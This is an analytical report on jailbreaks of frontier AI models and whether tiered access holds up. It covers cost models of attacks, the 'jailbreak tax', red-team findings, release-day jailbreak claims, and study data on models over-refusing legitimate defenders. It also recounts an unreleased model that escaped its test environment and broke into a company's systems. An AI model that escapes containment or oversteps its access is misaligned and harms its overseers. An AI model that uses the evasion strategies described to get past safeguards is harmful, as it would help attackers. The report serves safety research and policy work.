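To rely less on guesses about intent, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe completion, which teaches the model to give the most helpful answer its safety policy permits. The training process scores answers for safety instead of classifying users as good or bad. OpenAI observed that GPT-5 was safer than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, especially on dual-use prompts. The method lets the model give a student an outline without the details an attacker would need. But a professional who needs those details still does not get them, and the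 model still has to judge how much detail is dangerous.

An attacker can also divide a harmful project into parts that each look acceptable. OpenAI lists this as a threat to GPT-6 Astra and notes that the parts may be spread across several sessions, accounts and products. A system that judges each message separately could judge every one correctly and still help with the project. As a partial defense, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, and gives the monitors more of the context surrounding those requests. These users are in effect on a lower access tier than the general public. This defense depends on OpenAI identifying them, which is harder if they use several accounts.

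Like Anthropic, OpenAI does not expect to close every gap, and it thinks every model probably has some universal jailbreaks. Both companies therefore try to make serious jailbreaks hard to find, and they worry most about those an attacker can use repeatedly.

### Why reusable jailbreaks matter most

OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with hacking requires dozens to hundreds of turns, in which the model tries something, checks the result and tries again. In biology, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated advice on problems at different stages.

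Suppose a project takes 50 steps and each step has a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, which is close to the share of difficult cybersecurity cases that OpenAI's monitor missed. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 pass is 0.2⁵⁰, or about 10⁻³⁵. If the attacker instead has one reusable technique that gets each step through 99% of the time, the chance rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

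However, the technique has to be very reliable. With the same 99% success rate per step, a 200-step project would succeed only about 13% of the time. A jailbreak that works well in a short conversation may therefore fail on a long autonomous task.

Both calculations assume that the result of one step does not change the chances of the others. This is probably not quite true, because the same monitor checks every step of the same project, and if it misclassifies one request it may well misclassify the next. If all the steps passed or failed together, the chance of completing the project would be 20% without the reusable technique and 99% with it. The calculations can also overestimate the chance of success, because if the technique always fails on one essential kind of step, the project cannot succeed, however well the technique works on the others.

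The figure of 10⁻³⁵ also applies only if a single block ends the project. An attacker can often reword a blocked request and try again. If every attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, a step takes five attempts on average and the whole project takes about 250, of which safeguards would block about 200. An attacker with the reusable technique would need only about 51 attempts and would usually be blocked once or not at all. A universal jailbreak thus saves the attacker work and avoids most of the blocked attempts that might have led the developer to investigate.

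OpenAI argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker rises "exponentially" and the model also performs worse. The effort does grow exponentially with the number of steps if every block sends the attacker back to the beginning, but it grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the attacker can retry the blocked step and keep earlier progress. The protection a long project gives therefore depends on what happens after a block, such as whether the developer connects the failed attempts and closes the account.

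Many of the 50 steps may also need no jailbreak. If 45 of them look harmless and a jailbreak has a 20% chance of working on each of the other five, all five jailbreaks work on the first try about once in 3,000 attempts, even without a reusable technique. A skilled attacker may need the model for only one difficult step. OpenAI therefore prioritizes broadly reusable jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra but also tracks narrow ones that unblock an important step towards severe harm.

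## Why does a jailbreak of the public version undermine the whole policy?

A developer that offers one model in tiers wants only vetted users to have certain abilities. A jailbreak of the public version defeats that aim if four things are true: the public version has the restricted abilities, only safeguards block them, the jailbreak works for anyone who has it, and the model stays skilled while jailbroken. Anyone with the jailbreak and an ordinary account could then get the restricted tier's help, however carefully the developer vets applicants.

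### Is the restricted ability in the public version?

A jailbreak of the public version undermines the whole policy when the restricted version is the same model, because it can give anyone the capabilities reserved for vetted users. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. The problem also applies to most of what OpenAI's Daybreak Blue offers, because Blue gives vetted users publicly available models with fewer refusals.

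OpenAI's specially trained models are a less clear case. The first GPT-5.5-Cyber, released in May 2026, differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the full version, released in June, as "more permissive and more capable". According to OpenAI, the full version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

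A jailbreak cannot give GPT-5.5 training that it never had, so it could not close the 3.8-percentage-point gap with the restricted model. That gap may matter more than its size suggests if the tasks that only the restricted model solved were the hardest ones. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to everyone, already scored 96% as high as the restricted model.

### What else separates the tiers?

Vetted users get fewer refusals, but they have to follow rules on use and account security. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on extra account security, while organisations could instead confirm that their staff use phishing-resistant logins. These security rules make it harder to steal an approved account, but they don't prevent someone from jailbreaking the public version through an ordinary account.

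A jailbreaker may end up with fewer restrictions than a vetted professional. Some refusals remain in the restricted tiers, and a universal jailbreak that met Anthropic's definition would remove those too. The developer would also know less about the jailbreaker than about a vetted professional.

OpenAI can still restrict or ban an account that looks dangerous, so a jailbreak can get an attacker a particular answer without giving them secure, lasting access.

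### Can one person's jailbreak work for everyone?

A jailbreak that takes a lot of skill to find may take very little skill to use. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks that came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, professional red-teamers and academic papers. They could apply each one to a new question by a fixed procedure, without using an AI model to rewrite the question. Someone who received such a procedure could use it without understanding why it worked.

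However, developers also know about widely known jailbreak techniques. Before Fable 5's launch, one of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on it, using single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them. The test did not cover long conversations or new techniques, but it suggests that old jailbreaks copied from the internet are a poor measure of the danger. The main worry is a technique that the developer has not yet seen.

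The same prompt may also work from one account and fail from another, because GPT-6 Astra refuses more requests from higher-risk accounts. A shared jailbreak is therefore less universal than the argument assumes, but it could still work for many people with lower-risk accounts until the developer notices it.

### Does a jailbroken model keep its skill?

A jailbreak might get a model to answer but make the answer worse. The model may have to interpret a disguised question or follow long, distracting instructions while it works on the problem. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this loss of performance.

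It is difficult to measure how well a jailbroken model answers harmful questions. Only an expert can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and outsiders rarely have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues therefore used harmless biology and mathematics questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions by instructing them to refuse the subject, training them to refuse it, or rewording the mathematics questions so that they appeared to be about something like bombs. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers.

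They defined the tax as the fraction of normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals do not raise the tax. If a model normally gets 94% of sums right but only 8% when jailbroken, the tax is about 91%.

Across eight kinds of jailbreak, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. In one case, a jailbroken model gave a detailed solution to a problem about a smuggler's earnings but misapplied the pay rises and got 7 kilograms instead of 20. The original model had solved the same problem when it was about legal cargo. An attacker who could not check the working might have trusted the wrong answer.

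Nikolić and colleagues also found no clear link between how often a jailbreak got the model to answer and how much it reduced accuracy. This matters more for tiered access than the worst results do, because an attacker can try several jailbreaks on questions with known answers and keep the one that reduces accuracy least. A large average drop in accuracy is therefore little protection if even one working jailbreak causes only a small drop.

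Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, repeated the measurement on newer and stronger models. They used five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, and tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak. They kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly, with the jailbroken scores averaged over the jailbreaks:

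| Subject of the questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Hazard-related biology | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| DNA cloning | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from the DNA cloning questions. On the other four sets, its loss averaged only about 3.5%. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 also scored higher on all five sets than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, did without a jailbreak. For these questions, an attacker would do better with a jailbreak of the stronger model than with unrestricted access to the weaker one.

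Part of the explanation is that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the text of the question. A weak model often could not work out what the question was, whereas a stronger one could read it and answer normally. Nikolić and colleagues found no such benefit from larger models when they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight family, possibly because their most damaging jailbreaks had another AI rewrite the prompt. A stronger model may be unable to recover information that the rewriting garbled.

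An average over 28 jailbreaks can also mislead, because most of them no longer got past Anthropic's classifiers. Some elaborate disguises got past them more than half the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. But an automated attack that Davies and others had developed got past the biology classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals did open-ended biology research, using tools and delegating work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. The automated attack did much worse here than on single questions, which the researchers attribute to how they adapted it. They also had trouble getting the agents to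 keep up the disguises throughout a task. A skilled attacker might lose less performance, so the 40% average is weak evidence that long tasks are safe.

OpenAI got a very different result on long hacking tasks. It tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated search for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 on CyberGym, where a task can involve using software tools hundreds of times. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore lowered its score by only about 0.7%, less than a fiftieth of the average reduction in the biology test.

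With the blocking switched off, OpenAI could measure how skilled the jailbroken model remained, separately from whether the jailbreak could get past the safeguards. With the blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened its defences. Without the blocking, this attacker would have had a model almost as capable as ever. But UK AISI, using inside information about the safeguards, found universal jailbreaks that got Sol to complete long hacking tasks and appeared to preserve its skill on public benchmarks.

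Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models and used harmless questions, and OpenAI reported the figures for only one jailbreak. But an attacker needs only one good jailbreak, and both developers have found jailbreaks that barely reduce a strong model's performance on at least some tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe, unless they have tested the particular combination of model, jailbreak and task.

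### The cheapest way in

Even if a jailbreak would give an attacker everything in the restricted tier, they might have an easier way to get it. A simple model compares three options. The attacker can pass the developer's checks or fake their way through them (V), find or obtain a jailbreak (J), or do the job with a weaker substitute such as an open-weight model (S). Each cost includes money, time and the risk of getting caught, and S includes the extra work that a weaker model leaves to the attacker. The attacker's cost is then the lowest of the three:

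C = min(V, J, S)

Suppose that passing verification under a false identity costs $20,000 and doing the job with a substitute costs $5,000. Suppose also that discovering a new universal jailbreak costs $200,000, plus $100 for each project that uses it. An attacker who had to discover the jailbreak alone would not bother, because both other options are far cheaper.

Sharing changes this. If n projects split the cost of one discovery, the jailbreak costs each of them $200,000 ÷ n + $100:

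| Projects sharing the jailbreak | Cost of the jailbreak to each | Cheapest option | Cheapest option if no substitute can do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,100 | Substitute, $5,000 | False identity, $20,000 |
| 10 | $20,100 | Substitute, $5,000 | False identity, $20,000 |
| 11 | $18,282 | Substitute, $5,000 | Jailbreak, $18,282 |
| 41 | $4,978 | Jailbreak, $4,978 | Jailbreak, $4,978 |
| 100 | $2,100 | Jailbreak, $2,100 | Jailbreak, $2,100 |
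| 1,000 | $300 | Jailbreak, $300 | Jailbreak, $300 |

Attackers don't even have to agree to share the cost of finding a jailbreak. A hobbyist might spend months finding one out of curiosity and post it online. Everyone else would then pay only $100 per project, even though the jailbreak cost just as much to find. Knowing the cost of finding a jailbreak therefore does little to help a developer estimate what the next attacker will pay, unless the developer also knows whether finders share their work.

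In the same model, suppose the developer makes its identity checks so strict that faking them costs $1 million. The cheapest option for a lone attacker with no substitute rises from $20,000 to $200,100. For one of 100 projects sharing a jailbreak, the cost stays at $2,100. The stricter checks would still make applying harder for every honest applicant.

A quick repair raises the cost per project because fewer projects share the cost of the jailbreak. If the developer closes the jailbreak after 20 projects, each project has cost $10,100, and the substitute, where one exists, is again cheaper. The cost per project depends on how many projects finish before the repair, which may be far fewer than the number of people who have heard of the technique. An attacker must therefore choose between sharing the jailbreak, which spreads the cost but may help the developer discover it, and keeping it secret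 and bearing the whole cost.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues that attackers mostly don't need to jailbreak anything because it is usually easier to use open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which have far fewer restrictions and have closed most of the reasoning gap with proprietary models. It adds that state-sponsored hackers switched to running models on their own computers after developers banned the hackers from their services. If this is right, jailbreaks add little to the danger, and tiered access does little to reduce it.

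Talos doesn't measure that gap, however, and its size probably depends on the job. For a simple attack on a badly protected system, a weaker model may be good enough. For exploits that only the strongest models can write, an attacker could lose a lot by using a substitute, and would have to choose between false verification and a jailbreak. Tiered access is most useful for preventing these attacks, and they are also where a shared jailbreak undermines it most.

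### Refusing defenders and serving rule-breakers

A jailbreak can reverse the intended effect of the tiers, so that the safeguards mainly hinder people who follow the rules. The public version refuses a security professional who has not gone through vetting and asks openly for help, but it answers someone who uses a working jailbreak.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse honest defenders. They took 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students protect live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 refused 12.2% of them overall, including answers too vague to be useful. Claude refused 19.5%, nearly three times as many as the open-weight Llama.

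The models refused most often when the students' work most resembled an attacker's. They refused 34.3% of requests for help analysing malware and 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

Telling the models that the work was authorised did not help. Students who mentioned the competition or their role as defenders were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. Those students might have been asking about more sensitive things, so the researchers reworded the refused prompts to remove the claim of authorisation. The refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claims themselves had made refusals more likely.

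Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may treat a claim of authorisation as a sign of a jailbreak because attackers often make false ones. If so, even failed jailbreak attempts harm defenders by making honest explanations less credible. The study used models from 2024 and detected refusals by looking for typical phrases, so its percentages probably do not apply to the models of late 2026.

Under tiered access, only defenders who have applied and qualified can get help without having to persuade the model. A small company that discovers an intrusion at night may have done neither.

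Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the friction that arises when safeguards designed for the general public obstruct legitimate security work. Its main example is an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to help investigate, and switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Talos points out that Hugging Face could switch because running open-weight models is its business, and that most organisations lack the expertise to do so.

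The burden on unvetted users may grow as models get better at hacking, because developers then tighten the safeguards. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted, and that they might interrupt defensive work and even long tasks that seemed unrelated to cybersecurity. A developer that responds to a new jailbreak by widening its safety margin adds to this burden for all unvetted users, including those who have never tried a jailbreak.

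Talos advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep an unrestricted model in reserve. One design automatically sends refused requests to a model that the team controls. This lets the defender keep working, but the developer whose model refused can no longer monitor the work. If many defenders did the same, the public safeguards would push honest users towards the models that Talos expects attackers to use.

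The reversal is only partial. Vetted defenders still get help, and an attacker whose jailbreak has stopped working gets the same refusals as other users of the public version. The policy looks worst when a reliable jailbreak is circulating and many qualified defenders remain outside the restricted tier.

### When the argument fails

A narrow jailbreak leaves most of the boundary between the tiers intact, although it may be enough for an attacker who needs help with only one step. It is also less useful to share. If a project has five difficult steps and each needs its own $20,000 jailbreak, the full set costs $100,000. Another attacker with a different target may have no use for most of those jailbreaks.

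The argument also fails to the extent that the restricted model has abilities that the public one lacks. Restricting GPT-5.5-Cyber protected little because it differed little from GPT-5.5, but a bigger difference could protect a lot. OpenAI tested its newer models on recently disclosed flaws in the part of Chrome that runs website code. GPT-6 Astra turned them into working exploits 31.5% of the time, GPT-6 Sol did so at most 5.5% of the time, and GPT-6 Luna never succeeded. If OpenAI had sold only Sol and Luna to the public, no jailbreak of either could have supplied most of Astra's skill at this task. OpenAI instead released Astra with safeguards, so restricting access to that skill now depends on the safeguards holding.

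In other cases the jailbreak works perfectly but the attacker gains little or nothing new. Anthropic is concerned about help that people could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. An older jailbroken model can also be such a source. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, judged Sol's hacking abilities equal to those of GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. If that is right, someone who already had a working jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would gain little from jailbreaking Sol.

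But the gain depends on the task. UK AISI had both models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and Sol finished in seven of ten attempts while GPT-5.5 finished in two. A criminal planning that kind of attack would have good reason to prefer the newer model. Both models were weak against well-protected targets, and even a perfect jailbreak could not have given them skill they lacked. That weakness is less reassuring now than it was in July, because Astra is much more capable.

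Finally, the developer may catch attackers before they do any harm. Anthropic aims to make any remaining universal jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days so that its staff can look for attacks spread over many requests. Staff have many chances to notice a long hacking project but very few to catch a single dangerous answer, and banning the account will not take back an answer the attacker has already copied.

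## How long does it take, and what does it cost, to find a new jailbreak?

Published times range from ten minutes for one model to thousands of hours without success for another, and published costs range from $24 to more than $14,000. Some of this spread reflects real differences between safeguards, and the rest arises because testers differ in skill, in how much they can see of the safeguards, and in what they count as a success. Different results for the same model can therefore both be correct. In the summer of 2026, for example, government experts broke the hacking safeguards of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, while a nonprofit tried 1,500 attacks on the model and found no universal jailbreak.

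### Hours of expert work

The simplest measure is the time skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak. In a December 2025 talk, Davies compared two models released six months apart. The UK AISI team took about ten minutes to break the older one and more than seven hours to break the newer one, roughly 40 times as long.

Against the older model, the team used a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes were mostly spent trying out an existing technique. The seven hours on the newer model presumably included developing a new one. The comparison suggests that copying a published technique had stopped working, but not that inventing one had become forty times harder.

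Davies called time a rough metric. It also depends on how fast the attackers work, and they improve too. If attackers become twice as fast but still need seven hours to break a new model, the safeguards have become stronger even though the measured time is the same. Davies expected attacks to grow more sophisticated wherever determined people kept trying, and noted that the team had broken every model it had tested so far. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* likewise says that safeguards are improving but that every system tested remains vulnerable to some form of bypass.

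The team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harmful request. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about half an hour and others about five hours. Davies attributes these differences to targeted investment, such as in classifiers for a narrow set of dangerous subjects.

Greater intelligence seems to help much less. UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI ran a competition in which people attacked many models, and Davies compared each model's resistance with its score on a test of graduate-level science. Models with higher scores were slightly more resistant, but the scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A developer therefore can't rely on a model's greater capability to protect its restricted abilities.

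In April 2026 UK AISI tested the hacking safeguards of GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to the safeguards before those updates. Comparing it with the seven hours Davies reported doesn't show that progress had stopped, because the models differed and the testers had gained several months of practice.

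GPT-5.5 held up better in biology. Outside experts who kept trying could get the model itself to give dangerous answers, but OpenAI's monitor identified the most serious of these jailbreaks. This fits Davies's explanation. The *AI Security Leaderboard* notes that OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. OpenAI did not release a model that it treated as highly capable at hacking until February 2026, so its biology safeguards had probably had longer to mature.

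UK AISI then tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and reported jailbreaks to OpenAI, which strengthened the system in response. OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of the safeguards against hacking in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix these jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The repeated success is more worrying than the speed of any one search, because each repair apparently left another jailbreak that experts could find fairly quickly. OpenAI doesn't give a time for each round, so later jailbreaks may have taken longer to find as the safeguards improved.

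Assuming a specialist costs $200 an hour, six hours of work costs $1,200. That excludes the specialist's years of training, the team's existing tools and any help from the developer. But even several times that amount would be less than the $20,000 that a false identity might cost an attacker. Finding a new jailbreak could therefore make financial sense for a single project, even without sharing the cost.

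### How inside information speeds up the search

UK AISI had extensive grey-box access when it attacked GPT-5.6, meaning it had inside information that real attackers lack. Its testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts in real time.

An attacker learns much more from a failed attempt if they can see the classifier's scores. A customer without them may not know whether the model refused a request or a classifier blocked it, or how close the attempt came to succeeding. The scores may show that a blocked request almost got through. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to classifier scores, which let them refine their attacks.

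For an earlier test of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguard systems and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off some protections and enforcement measures during the test so the institute could study parts of the system separately. An outside attacker has to deal with all the protections at once and may lose an account while trying.

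Developers give testers these advantages to find weaknesses before criminals do. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably take longer, though it is unclear how much longer. If the lack of inside information made the search ten times slower, a six-hour search would take 60 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work. If it made the search a hundred times slower, it would take 600 hours, or about 15 weeks. A well-funded group could pay for either, but many lone criminals would probably give up.

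Developers also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one Nvidia A100 GPU. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would have cost just over $1 million. Because this was a broad search using several methods, the total is a poor guide to the cost of finding one jailbreak. Automated search has made jailbreaks easier to find, and OpenAI now has attacker models that find weaknesses with less computing power.

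### Thousands of hours without success

Anthropic has published very different results. Its testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the classifiers it described in January 2026 and found no universal jailbreak, according to the CNAS briefing. Before launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and other outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak, Quartz reported.

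A failed search can give a rough lower limit on the average time needed to find a jailbreak. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every T hours, the chance of finding none in 1,700 hours is e^(−1,700/T). That chance is 5% when T is about 570 hours, and lower when T is shorter. A test like Anthropic's would therefore suggest that the average is unlikely to be much less than 570 hours, which is nearly a hundred times the six hours UK AISI spent on GPT-5.5.

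But a large total number of hours can exaggerate how thorough a test was, because an experienced specialist might find in a day what a hundred beginners would never find. The calculation also doesn't apply to someone with a new method, because the steady rate describes only the methods the testers used.

UK AISI also took part in the Fable 5 test, so lack of skill can't explain that result. Fable 5 may have been harder to break, partly because of its unusually wide safety margin. UK AISI may also have spent less time on Fable 5 than on GPT-5.6, or had different access, but the pooled total for all testers isn't enough to tell.

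Anthropic also defines a universal jailbreak more strictly than UK AISI does. This could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because some of the jailbreaks UK AISI found for GPT-5.6 worked on long autonomous hacking tasks.

In its system card, Anthropic also calls Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers effective, but detecting undisguised hacking requests is only indirect evidence that they can withstand an expert's jailbreak attempts.

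### The price of an attack assembled from public techniques

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, measured the cost of finding a jailbreak in dollars. Its researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online communities. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester picked another 500 combinations by hand. They fixed every attack in advance instead of adapting it to the model's answers, and they had no inside information about the safeguards.

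The researchers tried the attacks on harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and hacking. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they used three stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in an area, and then on at least half of 24 others. If it passed both stages, the researchers tried it on all 72 requests for that area. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area counted as a universal jailbreak.

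| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 hand-picked attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

A universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for hacking alone cost $24. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack as working in every area tested, but the full report gives $58 as the average cost of finding an attack that works in at least one area.

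Expertise made a big difference against the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the attacks the tester picked by hand. Both kinds of attack did well in the same areas, so the tester was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently. Against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the hand-picked attacks produced no universal jailbreaks within the limits of the test.

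FAR.AI used other AI models to judge the answers and checked their judgments against 600 answers its staff had labelled. The AI judges wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows. FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so some of the jailbreaks might have produced detailed instructions that wouldn't work.

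The $14,000 figure is a lower limit that depends on the size of the test. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), in which case an attacker would need around 330 attempts on average. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random attacks and again found nothing, its lower limit would have been roughly ten times higher, even though the model was the same. There may also be no working attack of this kind to find, however much an attacker spends on this method.

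All the costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone who had to build one would pay far more than $58 for the first jailbreak. But an expert who adapts to the model's answers might break one of the stronger models for less than $14,000. FAR.AI uses the figures to compare models, and a gap of more than two hundredfold probably reflects a real difference between them.

A newer model isn't always harder to break. The hand-picked attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four areas. Two older models from the stronger companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, resisted every attack in the test. How much the company invests seems to matter more than how old the model is, as Davies also found.

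A cheap jailbreak of Grok 4.5 gives attackers another possible substitute for OpenAI's and Anthropic's restricted tiers, though it does not give them access to those tiers. FAR.AI warns that attackers who fail with one model can try others.

### Why UK AISI and FAR.AI can both be right about GPT-5.6

The two tests of GPT-5.6 differed in almost every respect:

| | UK AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Experts developed new attacks over several rounds | 1,500 combinations fixed in advance |
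| Information | The monitor's reasoning, policy wording and classifier verdicts | The model's replies |
| Tasks | Included long autonomous hacking tasks | Single requests, sometimes with scripted follow-up messages |
| Version | Several versions as OpenAI improved the safeguards | The public version, in the week of 13 July 2026 |
| Universal jailbreaks | Found in every round | None found |

FAR.AI excluded methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust the attack to its responses. It notes that these methods can work particularly well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. They also cost much more, because each attack requires a new search against the live model. UK AISI's experts had unusually good information and could learn from every failed attempt.

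When OpenAI published its safety report for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, it had already worked to fix the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. FAR.AI tested the model the following week, so if those fixes worked, it could have failed even with UK AISI's jailbreaks.

GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern. UK AISI jailbroke it in six hours in April, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested the model at the end of June. Here too, OpenAI had changed the safeguards between the tests, which may explain some of the difference.

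The results suggest that GPT-5.6 could withstand someone who combined public techniques without adapting them, but not a skilled team with inside information and permission to keep trying. Most people who want to misuse a model are probably more like FAR.AI's simulated attacker, and a policy that only had to stop them could work fairly well. But one skilled person can share a jailbreak with many others, so the typical attacker's ability is a poor measure of the danger.

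Neither test measured how long a skilled outsider would need without inside information. This case matters most for tiered access because it covers capable criminals and state-sponsored hackers using ordinary accounts. For such attackers, FAR.AI's result is too optimistic and UK AISI's is probably too pessimistic.

### Jailbreak claims on release day

People often claim to have jailbroken a new model within hours or days of its release. One of the best known is a hacker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator. Shortly after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" it and posted screenshots with information about hacking, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what Pliny said were the model's internal instructions.

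Anthropic disputed the claim. It told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, already public information. The method got the model to continue after it had refused, which Anthropic described as a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. Getting past the model's refusals did not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious dangers. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

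Fable 5 passes risky requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so a screenshot of a conversation that began with Fable 5 may show an answer from Opus 4.8. Such an answer would tell us very little about access to the restricted tier.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Under the broader CNAS definition, Pliny could have jailbroken Fable 5 without giving anyone a useful new ability.

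Screenshots are weak evidence even if they are authentic. The person posting them chooses which answers to show and can leave out hundreds of failures. There is usually no fixed set of requests, so nobody can calculate a success rate, and an expert may not have checked whether the answers would work. Anthropic's rebuttal is also limited, because outsiders can't inspect its usage records and the company had an interest in defending a model it had just launched. Amazon's report on Fable 5 later that month was stronger evidence because Anthropic and the US government could review the evidence behind it.

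Davies observed that jailbreaking looks very easy on social media and may look very hard in companies' papers. Both impressions can arise because, in his figures, the time needed to break a model depends on the subject. If a model takes five hours to break for biological weapons but ten minutes for other harmful subjects, someone can post an embarrassing answer on release day while the most important safeguards remain intact.

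*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, worked on Fable 5 on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN could finish testing, so Hall considers 11 a minimum.

0DIN's result may not conflict with the pre-launch test in which Fable 5 complied with none of 30 public jailbreak techniques. That test covered requests for help with cyberattacks, and 0DIN may have used other techniques, other subjects or a lower standard of success. A jailbreak can also work without being universal. The fall from 130 to 11 is better evidence than the count for Fable 5 alone because it compares successive models from the same company, though the shortened test may explain some of the drop.

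### Results for newer models

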